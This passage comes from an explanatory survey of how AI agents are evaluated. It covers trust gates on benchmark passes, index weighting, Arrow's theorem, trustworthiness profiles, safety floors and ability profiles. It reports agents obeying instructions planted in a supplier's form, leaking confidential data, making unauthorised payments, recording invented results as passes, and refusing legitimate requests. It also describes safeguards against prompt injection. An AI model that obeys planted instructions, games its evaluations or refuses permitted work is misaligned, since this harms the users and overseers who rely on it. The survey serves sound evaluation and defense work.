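A pass is trusted only if it clears all four checks. When five agents were tested on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 42.2% of 180 passes did, and most of the rest failed because repeated runs gave different results.

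The agents did not necessarily cheat on the other passes. A pass fails the first check if nobody can run the grader offline, and it fails the fourth if repeated runs disagree, even if the agent earned the recorded pass. The checks also miss some cheating, because an invented value looks computed if the agent prints it from a script. But some recorded passes scored zero when the benchmark's own grader ran again, which is hard to excuse. Sediqin and colleagues call their rule "a gate, not a score" and don't average the four checks, because an invented answer and an unstable one call for different responses.

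### From tasks to a mean

An average over tasks depends on which tasks the designer included and how many of each kind. HLE-Diamond, a test of 1,000 very hard questions, is half reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Both scored 78% on reasoning, so the four-point gap came entirely from the knowledge questions, where they scored 58% and 50%. If the test had three reasoning questions for every knowledge question, the gap would have been two points.

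Removing easy questions has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 questions in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both can also solve the 30, their scores on the full test would differ by about six points instead of 11. Dropping questions that every leading model can answer is sensible, but it also gives an advantage in physics more weight when Artificial Analysis combines CritPt with other tests.

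### How scaling can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent C scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a security test, while agent D scores 70 and 65. C has the higher average, 70 to 67.5. But the scores of all the agents tested range from 50 to 100 on coding and only from 40 to 70 on security, so an evaluator might rescale each test so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. C then gets 0.80 and 0.33, an average of 0.57. D gets 0.40 and 0.83, an average of 0.62, which is now the higher of the two.

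Rescaling has changed the weights but not the agents' results. A point on security now counts for 1/30 and a point on coding for 1/50, which reduces coding's share of the weight from 50% to 37.5%. C is 20 points ahead on coding and 15 behind on security, so it wins only if coding has more than 15/35 of the weight, or about 43%. Averaging the raw scores is no more neutral than rescaling them, because it assumes that a point is worth the same on both tests.

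This kind of rescaling also makes the result depend on which other agents took the tests. If a weak agent that scores 60 on coding and 10 on security is added, the security range becomes 10 to 70. This raises C's average to 0.73 and D's to 0.66, so C is ahead again.

Artificial Analysis avoids that problem by fixing the range in advance. The largest knowledge-work test in its Intelligence Index is AA-Briefcase. It produces Elo ratings, which come mainly from comparing agents' work in pairs. To put a rating on the same scale as the other tests, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The test has 15% of the weight, so 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, those 100 points would be worth 1.5. Leading models are often only a point or two apart, so the choice of divisor alone could change their order.

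### Choosing what goes into an index

The company also has to choose the tests. For version 5 of the index, released in October 2026, it favoured harder questions and private ones, and 60% of the weight is now on tests with private questions or withheld answers, which developers cannot easily train on. It weights its four categories equally, which is a judgement about their importance. The tests also change quickly. In version 5, 55% of the weight is on tests that were not in the index in June, according to the weights published then by Artificial Analysis (2026).

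The change altered the ranking of models that were already out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published at the end of September, reported a score of 53 for Gemini 4 Argon on the older version, level with GPT-6 Astra and one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Four weeks later, under version 5, Argon had 50, Astra 57 and Sol 55. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) widened from 3 points to 12. The newer tests may well reveal differences that the older ones missed. But a buyer who chose Argon in September because it had drawn level with Astra would have been relying as much on Artificial Analysis' choice of tests as on the models.

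No model led all nine tests in version 5, and six models led at least one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Rule-breaking has little effect on the index score because the office automation test, which penalises it, has 5% of the weight. Argon led that test with 78%. If it had broken a rule in all 657 tasks and scored zero, its index score would have fallen only from 50 to about 46.

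An overall rank can also mislead a buyer who needs one particular skill. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index in November, third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index, Neon scored 59 in Google's coding tool and Fable 5.2 scored 58 in Anthropic's. The one-point difference is too small to matter, but Neon cost $6.86 a task and Fable 5.2 cost $15.47. A firm that mainly wants its scripts repaired would get equally good results from Neon for less than half the price.

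A higher index score for the same model may hide a worse result on one type of task. At its highest effort setting, Neon scored 28.0% on questions about long professional documents, compared with 33.4% at the next setting down. That test has only 100 tasks, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Still, a firm that receives invoices as PDFs has reason to try both settings before paying for the higher one.

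### Comparing agents without weights

Nobody needs to choose weights when one agent Pareto-dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neon in Google's tool dominates Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's on coding score and cost, so it would rank higher under any positive weights and any rescaling that preserves the order on each dimension. Rescaling could reverse the order of C and D because neither dominates the other.

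The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. Kapoor and colleagues drew frontiers of accuracy against cost for all nine benchmarks and found that, on average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had by far the lowest price per unit of text of the models whose prices they quote, was on the frontier for seven.

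The test was stricter than simple dominance because it also excluded any agent that a mixture of two others could beat, for example by sending 30% of tasks to one and 70% to the other. Compared with any single rival, some of the excluded models were therefore still better on either accuracy or cost. The frontier also depends on how one measures cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in dollars, and for three of eight when it was measured in tokens, the units of text that models process. Prices also change quickly, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

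One agent is less likely to dominate another as the number of dimensions grows. If two agents' results were unrelated across d dimensions, the chance that one beat the other on all of them would be 2^(1 − d), which is 50% for two dimensions, 6% for five and under 1% for eight. Real scores tend to rise together, so dominance is more common than that, but many choices still involve a trade-off. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, so the choice between them depends on how much a buyer values three percentage points.

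### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An evaluator could try to avoid the problem of scales by ignoring the scores and using only the order in which each test ranks the models. The tests would then be like voters and the models like candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It always gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
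- If every voter prefers X to Y, X comes above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on any other candidate.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks and show how a common method, ranking models by how often they beat one another, breaks the third condition. In their example, nine tasks rank three models:

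| Number of tasks | Original order | Order with V added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, V, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, V, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, V |

Before V is added, X and Y tie with ten wins each. V loses to Y on all nine tasks but to X on only six, so adding it puts Y ahead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives X 17 wins, an apparent slip that does not affect the order.) The ranking of X and Y relative to each other stays the same on every task.

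Another method is to rank one model above another if it does better on most tests, but this can break the first condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of academic subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore loses to another by two measures to one, and there is no overall winner. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but the researchers were searching for them, so this doesn't mean that most sets of three models produce one.

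There are at least two ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The first is to average the scores, because the theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone. C's and D's raw averages do not depend on which other agents took the tests. But somebody then has to decide how points on different tests compare, which brings back the problem of scaling. The second arises because the theorem requires the method to work for every possible pattern of rankings, and real tests may not produce the patterns that cause inconsistency. If the models can be placed along a line, say from fast to accurate, and each measure ranks one position highest and models lower the further they are from it, majority voting among the measures gives a consistent order. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that Gordienko and colleagues examined, 1,426 showed this pattern in all 57 subjects.

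Zhang and Hardt also looked at 18 existing benchmarks and found that the more the ranking of models differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more an irrelevant change could alter the combined ranking. Such changes included adding weak models, or adding random errors to a task's answer key, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. They looked for the largest shift they could produce, so everyday changes would usually have a smaller effect. Although this pattern was observed in those benchmarks and does not follow from Arrow's theorem, it is a reason to be wary of combining safety benchmarks into one ranking, since their rankings of the safest models often differ.

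### Why more tasks may not make a ranking more precise

If a ranking looks uncertain, the obvious remedy is to add tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show that this may achieve very little. They analysed 22 benchmarks, including the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and asked how well a ranking of models would hold up with different tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. Their measure, called precision here to keep it apart from an agent's own reliability, runs from 0 to 1:

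precision = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts))

M is how much the models differ overall. T is how much their relative performance changes from task to task, S is how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks reduces T/t and the noise term but does not reduce S/s.

If M and T are 1, S is 0.5 and E is 3.3 (all invented values), precision with 50 tasks and two scaffolds is 0.77. Adding tasks without limit would raise it only to 0.80. Using four scaffolds on 25 tasks each would raise it to 0.83 with the same number of runs.

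In the real data, adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised the precision of model rankings by at most 0.097. Most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the rest had three, so the estimates of how much scaffolds matter are uncertain. The problem mainly affects people who want to rank models. It matters less to a buyer choosing between complete agents, each with a fixed scaffold, because the precision of agent rankings was already between 0.935 and 0.994.

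The same study also gives a reason for combining benchmarks. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected precision from 0.44 to 0.75. A combined score can therefore be the better guide to broad ability, as the evidence for a general factor also suggests. But even a precise ranking of broad ability doesn't show the firm how many points of coding skill make up for a point of security.

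### Choosing one agent

Defenders of single scores can reply that a buyer eventually has to choose one agent. If no agent is best on every measure, that choice implies a view of which measures matter more, so the buyer might as well use weights that experts have thought about. Artificial Analysis says its index may not suit every use but is more useful for comparing language models than any other metric. The exact weights often matter little for a first look at general ability, because capability scores mostly rise together.

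The buyer, however, usually knows better than the publisher of an index how much weight each test should get for a particular job. Suppose the firm expects 200 script repairs a year, and each failure costs it $50 of a clerk's time. One more point on the coding test would save it about $100 a year. If it also expects 50 fraudulent invoices a year and loses $4,000 whenever one succeeds, one more point on the security test would save about $2,000. C's 20-point lead on coding would therefore save about $2,000 a year and D's 15-point lead on security about $30,000, so D is the better choice.

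Now suppose the firm requires a person to approve any payment over $100, so a successful fraud costs at most $100. D's advantage on security falls to $750, and C becomes the better choice. The right weights therefore depend on the firm's safeguards, which the publisher of an index cannot know. These calculations assume the benchmark rates would hold in the firm's inbox. The firm can at least write down its assumptions before it sees the results and let others challenge them.

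To do this, the firm needs the separate scores. *Coding Agent Index Methodology* explains that Artificial Analysis publishes them for its coding index so buyers can apply their own weights. Separate scores also let the firm set a minimum. C gave in to half of the attacks and D to about a third. A firm that finds both rates unacceptable can reject both agents, whereas a ranking would still put one of them first.

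## Profiles that report each part of trustworthiness separately

In their Holographic Agent Assessment Framework, Qi and colleagues propose five properties and report a separate score for each as a profile. They deliberately publish no all-purpose total, but a buyer who knows its priorities can calculate one using its own weights.

### The five properties

| Property | What the agent should do | A failure, from the test scenarios |
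|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Complete legitimate requests correctly and in full | Refuses a new employee's legitimate lookup because it looks sensitive |
| Robustness | Behave as intended despite hostile or faulty input | Obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's onboarding form |
| Safety | Stay within its permissions and get confirmation before risky actions | Sends confidential data to an outside auditor because the user says the legal department asked for it |
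| Social-ethical alignment | Treat people fairly, resist manipulation and protect other people's information | Filters people by whether they have children at school, because the user falsely says it did so last week |
| Operational integrity | Cope with tool failures and tight budgets, and leave an auditable record | Uses up a quota of three tool calls without prioritising the steps of a four-step trip |

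Here "reliability" means doing legitimate work properly, not the consistency across repeated runs that Rabanser and colleagues measured. An agent cannot get a perfect profile by refusing everything, because refusing a harmful request counts as a success but refusing a legitimate one counts against reliability.

### Thirteen systems on 100 scenarios

To try out the profile, Qi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios set in a simulated environment with invented data. The agent had five tools for searching documents, querying a database, reading files, writing files and sending messages. Of the scenarios, 26 tested reliability, 20 tested robustness, 22 tested safety, 18 tested social-ethical alignment and 14 tested operational integrity. An agent's score on each property is the share of that property's scenarios it passed.

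Each scenario also has a severity from 1 to 5. Reliability scenarios have a severity of 1 or 2, and safety and social-ethical scenarios have a severity of 4 or 5. Weighted failure is the total severity of the failed scenarios divided by the total severity of all 100. The published figures fit only one total for all 100 scenarios, 366 points, and about half of those points must come from the safety and social-ethical scenarios.

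The 13 systems came from seven model families, and each ran once per scenario. They included two open-weight OpenAI models but none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

| System | Reliability | Robustness | Safety | Social-ethical | Operational | Weighted failure | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.153 | 0.022 |
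| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.301 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.407 | 0.115 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.418 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.462 | 0.443 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.481 | 0.000 |

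*Seven of the 13 systems in Qi and colleagues' experiment. Higher is better in the first five columns of scores, lower in the last two.*

Llama-3.1-8B ties with the larger Llama-3.1-70B on three properties and scores higher on the other two, so a buyer choosing between them on these scores doesn't need to decide how much each property matters. The smaller model's better conduct seems unlikely to come from a lack of ability, because it also passed every reliability and operational scenario.

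GLM-5 and Llama-3.1-8B are a real trade-off. GLM-5 is ahead by 0.14 on safety and 0.22 on social-ethical alignment, and Llama-3.1-8B is ahead by 0.10 on robustness. Since they tie on the other two properties, Llama-3.1-8B has the higher weighted total only if

0.10 × robustness weight > 0.14 × safety weight + 0.22 × social-ethical weight

If safety and social-ethical alignment have equal weights, Llama-3.1-8B scores higher than GLM-5 only when robustness counts for more than about 3.6 times as much as either. With robustness weighted at 60% and the other two at 20% each, GLM-5 scores 0.843 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.831. Raising robustness to 70% and lowering the others to 15% each changes the scores to 0.857 for GLM-5 and 0.873 for Llama-3.1-8B.

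The second set of weights might suit the firm with the accounts inbox, because strangers can send it invoices containing planted instructions, and the robustness scenarios test how an agent handles these. Many of the safety and social-ethical scenarios involve a user who asks for something improper. Those may matter less to the firm if its only user is a clerk it trusts.

Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-oss-20B have almost the same weighted failure, 0.407 and 0.418, but different weaknesses. The Llama model never followed a planted instruction, while GPT-oss-20B failed eight of the 20 robustness scenarios. A filter for planted instructions would therefore be much more useful for GPT-oss-20B, but readers could not tell this from weighted failure alone.

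Qi and colleagues say the profiles reveal trade-offs that a leaderboard would hide. Among the systems a buyer would consider, their table contains only one such trade-off, between GLM-5 and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B dominates ten of the others, and GLM-5 dominates the eleventh, Mistral-Large-2. Weighted failure also ranks GLM-5 first and Llama-3.1-8B second, so a buyer using that single number would have reached the same shortlist. In this experiment, the profile was more useful for deciding what to fix than for choosing a system.

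### How much 22 scenarios can show

GLM-5 passed 15 of the 22 safety scenarios (95% Wilson interval 0.47 to 0.84), and Llama-3.1-8B passed 12 (0.35 to 0.73). Because these intervals overlap widely, the experiment can't establish which model is safer. The evidence that Llama-3.1-8B is more robust than GLM-5 is even weaker, because it rests on two scenarios that Llama-3.1-8B passed and GLM-5 failed. If the models were equally robust, two differences would still favor the same model half the time. The evidence that Llama-3.1-8B is safer than Llama-3.1-70B is stronger, since Llama-3.1-70B passed only three safety scenarios and its interval (0.05 to 0.33) lies entirely below that of Llama-3.1-8B.

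A firm that requires a minimum safety score has to decide whether the minimum applies to the observed score or to the lower end of the interval. With a minimum of 0.50, GLM-5 passes if the firm uses its observed score of 0.68 but fails if the firm uses the lower end, 0.47. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the lower end of the interval for an agent's track record, which it calls "conservative trust", for high-stakes decisions. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the agent. If GLM-5 had passed 30 of 44 scenarios, which is the same rate, its lower end would have been 0.53, above the minimum.

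The paper's text also does not match its table. The text gives a median safety score of 0.18 and lists GLM-5 as the only system above 0.50. In the table, the median is 0.23, and Mistral-Large-2 (0.64) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.55) also score above 0.50. The table is more reliable because its scores correspond to whole numbers of scenarios. The broader finding still holds, since ten of the 13 systems failed most of the safety scenarios.

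The systems differed little in reliability and operational integrity. None failed more than three of the 26 reliability scenarios or two of the 14 operational ones. These 40 scenarios were probably too easy, so only three of the profile's five properties give a buyer much information. Qi and colleagues infer instead that modern models have largely solved ordinary tasks, but the best agents in the Princeton study still failed about a fifth of their tasks.

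Because the profile scores each property on a different set of scenarios, it also doesn't show how often an agent would meet two demands in the same run. Qi and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for the same gap.

### The repair test

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether evaluators can use a profile to repair an agent. Qi and colleagues began with a different model, Qwen3-8B, on an earlier set of 24 scenarios. It failed four of them. It obeyed planted instructions in two, sent confidential data outside the organisation in another, and forwarded personnel data under emotional pressure in the fourth. These failures carried 17 of the 81 severity points, which gives a weighted failure of 0.210.

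They then added two safeguards. The first marks everything a tool returns as untrusted data and tells the agent never to follow instructions in it. The second blocks risky actions, such as sending a message or writing to a protected folder, as if they needed a person's approval. With both safeguards, Qwen3-8B failed only one scenario, in which the user directly asked it to send confidential data, and its weighted failure fell to 0.062. It did not start refusing legitimate requests.

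The same two safeguards lowered weighted failure in all 13 systems without being tuned for each one. For GPT-oss-120B and Llama-3.1-8B, it fell to zero. The drop was small only for Qwen3-32B, which went from 0.462 to 0.443, or from 169 severity points to 162. Since no scenario is worth more than five points, that is a gain of about two scenarios.

Qi and colleagues use Qwen3-32B's profile to explain the exception. The model had already passed every robustness scenario, so the first safeguard, which defends against planted instructions, had no failures to prevent. Its failures were in safety, where it passed two of 22 scenarios, and social-ethical alignment, where it passed two of 18. In most of these failures, the user directly asked for a disclosure or for biased treatment.

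The profile alone does not establish that account, though it is plausible. Llama-3.1-70B has nearly the same profile, with perfect robustness and very low scores on the same two properties, yet its weighted failure fell from 0.407 to 0.115. Llama-3.1-8B's failures were also all in those two properties, and all of them disappeared. The difference must lie in how Qwen3-32B responded to particular requests. Qi and colleagues have released the trajectories, so others can look for it in them.

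The cause of the other systems' improvement is also unclear. The scoring rule counts an attempt at a forbidden action as a failure even if the second safeguard blocks it, so that safeguard could improve the score only by changing what the agent tried to do. The repaired systems also ran with a different system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. GPT-oss-120B had originally failed three reliability and two operational scenarios, which neither safeguard was meant to address, and those failures disappeared too. The new prompt may have fixed them, or they may have been chance results, since each system had only one run per scenario in each condition. For the repaired systems, Qi and colleagues report only the weighted figure and not the five scores, so readers can tell which properties improved only where the figure is zero.

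### Vetoes and floors

Qwen3-32B scored perfectly on three of the five properties but failed 36 of the 40 scenarios for the other two. A hurried reader might just count the perfect scores. Other designs guard against this with rules that stop good results from making up for a serious failure.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. It converts each measurement to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). It prescribes no weights, so anyone who needs a total must declare and justify their own before scoring. Three vetoes override the normal bands. If at least 40% of a benchmark's test items appear in the model's training data, the evaluator discards the result. If at least 20% of an agent's steps are unsafe,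 its safety band drops to 0 and the evaluator flags it as unsuitable for deployment. If the agent seeks confirmation for fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its oversight band is capped at 1.

The thresholds for unsafe steps and confirmation seem too lenient for an agent that handles money. The unsafe-action rate counts steps, and any rate below 5% gets the top band. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to process each invoice, and one of them is always an unauthorised payment. Its unsafe-action rate is 2.5%, so it gets the top band despite making an unauthorised payment on every invoice. The veto on confirmation also makes scores drop sharply just below 80%. An agent that seeks confirmation for 80% of its high-impact actions gets the top band on that measure, while one at 79% can get no more than 1 for oversight. Raza and colleagues allow for revising the thresholds and say the framework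 still needs testing on real systems.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. It is a working draft whose lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Each profile is a claim about one deployed agent, stating how independently it works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The profile also includes floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions the agent must meet whatever its average performance. If the agent fails a safety floor, nobody may issue the profile.

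One worked example is an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime. It may read case data, draft a report and recommend what to do, but an analyst has to approve the outcome. Its floors include never trying to close a case, make a regulatory filing or contact a customer, and never inventing facts in a report. The claim lasts for one month, or until someone makes a material change to the model, tools, controls or type of case.

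For the accounts inbox, the firm could set a floor of no attempted payments to accounts missing from the supplier's record. The agent that makes one unauthorised payment in every 40 steps would then fail at once. But how reliably the floor catches unsafe agents depends on how many test runs the firm does. An agent that attempts such a payment in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of passing 50 runs without attempting one.

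Hsu and colleagues also test the people who are supposed to supervise the agent. If approvers accept almost everything without thinking, the agent is in practice working alone, and the profile should describe it that way. Evaluators can measure how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They can also insert harmless but wrong proposals to see whether anyone catches them. For example, requiring a person to approve payments over $100 limits a firm's losses only if that person reads the requests.

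These profiles are hard to compare. If two banks test agents in their own systems, with their own data and controls, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the agents. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a separate test for comparing agents, run in a shared environment with hidden scenarios, but nobody has built it yet.

A single score can also include a veto. *AgentAudit* (2026) reports ten scores, each out of 100, and a weighted total, but caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to what the tools returned, or integrity of execution scores below 30. With equal weights, an agent with 25 for security and 95 for everything else would average 88 but receive 30. If its security score rose to 30, it would receive 88.5. The cap prevents high scores elsewhere from offsetting a very low score in one of these three areas, but in this example a five-point gain in security raises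 the total by 58.5 points.

### Who chooses the dimensions, and whether they overlap

Researchers disagree on the parts of trustworthiness. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also lists five, but they are safety with robustness, alignment with human oversight, transparency, privacy, and regulatory compliance. The same failure can therefore count against different dimensions. An agent that obeys a planted instruction loses marks for robustness under Qi and colleagues' scheme and for safety under Raza and colleagues', while Syed and colleagues combine the two. An agent's safety score under one scheme is therefore a poor guide to its safety score under another.

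The choice of dimensions can also implicitly weight the results. Privacy is one of five dimensions for Syed and colleagues but only part of one of eight for Raza and colleagues, so a reader who counts the good and bad dimensions will give privacy more weight in the first scheme. Hsu and colleagues leave out fairness and cybersecurity because other frameworks cover them. No list will suit every buyer, but an evaluator who publishes the result of each scenario lets buyers regroup the results under their own headings.

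If two dimensions measure nearly the same thing, reporting both counts it twice. Qi and colleagues classify leaks of sensitive information as failures of both safety and social-ethical alignment. Across their 13 systems, scores on those two properties correlate at 0.58, while robustness correlates at only 0.18 with safety and 0.02 with social-ethical alignment. Estimates from 13 systems are rough, but resisting a planted instruction seems to differ from resisting an improper request by the user. Merging robustness with the others would therefore lose more information than merging safety with social-ethical alignment.

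An evaluator can also check for overlap by leaving out one measure and seeing which problems the others miss. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, many of the flagged tasks failed only one of the four checks, so dropping that check would have made a doubtful result look sound.

### Whether people can use a profile

A profile is harder to read than a single score, and there is little evidence about how people use one. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard at the bank BNP Paribas that shows a model's benchmark results under twelve requirements based on the EU AI Act. Ten people answered factual questions about an evaluation, some from the raw result files and some from the dashboard. They took 56 seconds on average with the files and 30 with the dashboard, and got more answers right with the dashboard.

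This evidence is encouraging but limited. Everyone used the two formats in the same order, which may have affected the times, and most participants were research staff, not the compliance reviewers who would use the dashboard at work. The questions tested whether participants could find facts, not whether they made better decisions about deployment. The dashboard also hid how many tests lay behind each score, because it grouped the tests under requirements.

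People who design profiles often add a single overall score anyway. Quériaux and colleagues' dashboard has a "Trust Factor", a weighted average of four security-related requirements. *AgentAudit* includes a total because ten scores are hard to compare across many agents. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a dashboard meant to show strengths and trade-offs rather than pick one best model, but it also reports an average to help people choose. A total does little harm if readers also look at the profile, but nobody has shown that they do.

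### Gaming the parts

A developer can improve one part of a profile while making another worse. The easiest way to look safe is to refuse more requests. This would lower the reliability score in Qi and colleagues' profile, but a buyer who looks only at the safety column would miss the drop. *TACT-Bench* (2026) combines safe refusals and completed harmless tasks in one score. For each attack, it gives credit for a safe refusal in proportion to the share of matching harmless tasks the agent completes. An agent that refuses every attack and completes half of the harmless tasks scores 0.5, and one that refuses everything scores zero.

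Raza and colleagues discourage excessive refusal by setting a target range for the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, which is 85% to 95% by default. But this means a model that refuses every unsafe request scores lower than one that complies with one in ten. They already have a separate target for safe requests, where excessive refusal does harm, so the upper limit on refusing unsafe ones seems unnecessary.

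Developers can also omit results they don't like. Quériaux and colleagues' Trust Factor leaves out any requirement that nobody tested and spreads its weight over the rest. Suppose a model scores 0.40 on resistance to cyberattacks, which has 35% of the weight, and 0.90 on each of the other three requirements. Its Trust Factor is 72.5 out of 100, but it would be 90 if nobody ran the cyberattack tests. The dashboard marks the requirement as untested only in the table under the headline figure.

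Buyers can rarely fill such gaps from another source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

When a profile covers five or more properties, most sellers will have at least one good score to advertise. Nine of the 13 systems that Qi and colleagues tested, including Qwen3-32B, have a perfect score on at least one property. Hsu and colleagues class an agent as "unprofiled" if there is no evidence for the claims about it. A buyer can likewise fix the list of properties before asking sellers for results, and treat a missing score as a failure.

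## Ability profiles that predict success on new tasks

The scores in Qi and colleagues' profile are averages over scenarios. GPT-oss-20B's reliability score of 0.88 suggests that it will fail about one legitimate request in eight, but doesn't show which ones. To predict which requests an agent will fail, an evaluator has to describe the tasks as well as the agent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates how much of each ability a task demands and estimates, on the same scale, how much of that ability a system has.

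*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates ability profiles with the high jump. If we know an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height, but we can predict very little from an 85% success rate alone, because we don't know how high the bar was.

### From ratings to forecasts

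ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a test item is and how long a competent person would need to finish it, both of which make the item harder without requiring more ability. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten could solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and so on. GPT-4o applied every rubric to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. A nineteenth rating gives the chance that a guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

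Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items and plotted each model's success against the level of each demand. Most items demand several abilities, so a model might fail an item with easy arithmetic because the item also requires advanced chemistry. To limit this problem, they left an item out of the plot for one demand if any of its other demands was higher.

Finally, they fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each plot. A model's ability score is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science, based on 3,785 qualifying items, so it should usually succeed at level 3 and usually fail at level 5.

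The ability score depends much less than an average does on which items the evaluator chose. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of those items right. If the evaluator included the level-5 items 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Unlike a capability index, the ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

To forecast success on a new item, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on each model's results. It estimates the chance of success from the item's 19 ratings, without using the ability scores. A simpler formula in the supplement to the 2026 version by Zhou and colleagues does use them. For an ability a and a demand d, it uses the same curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1:

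1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

The formula then averages the results over all the demands, with an adjustment for guessing.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the firm wants an agent to trace a disputed payment through months of invoices, orders and credit notes. The task needs a lot of planning and little specialist knowledge. (ADeLe's first version has no planning scale, but Prunty and colleagues' set of abilities includes one.) Two invented agents, E and F, have opposite strengths:

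| | Planning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent E's ability | 4 | 2 |
| Agent F's ability | 2 | 4 |
| Demand of the payment task | 3 | 1 |

E exceeds both demands by one level, which gives 73% for each. F falls one level short on planning, which gives 27%, and exceeds the knowledge demand by three levels, which gives 95%. The geometric mean of each agent's two figures (the square root of their product) puts the chance of success at 73% for E and 51% for F. Yet both agents would average 62% on a benchmark where half the items have these demands and half have them swapped.

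The forecast for F depends on how the abilities combine. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, F has a 27% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with a rule that penalizes weak abilities slightly less than the geometric mean does. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule that gives extra weight to the weakest ability, because it made abilities easier to estimate in simulations. They left open which rule real tasks follow.

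### What existing benchmarks demand

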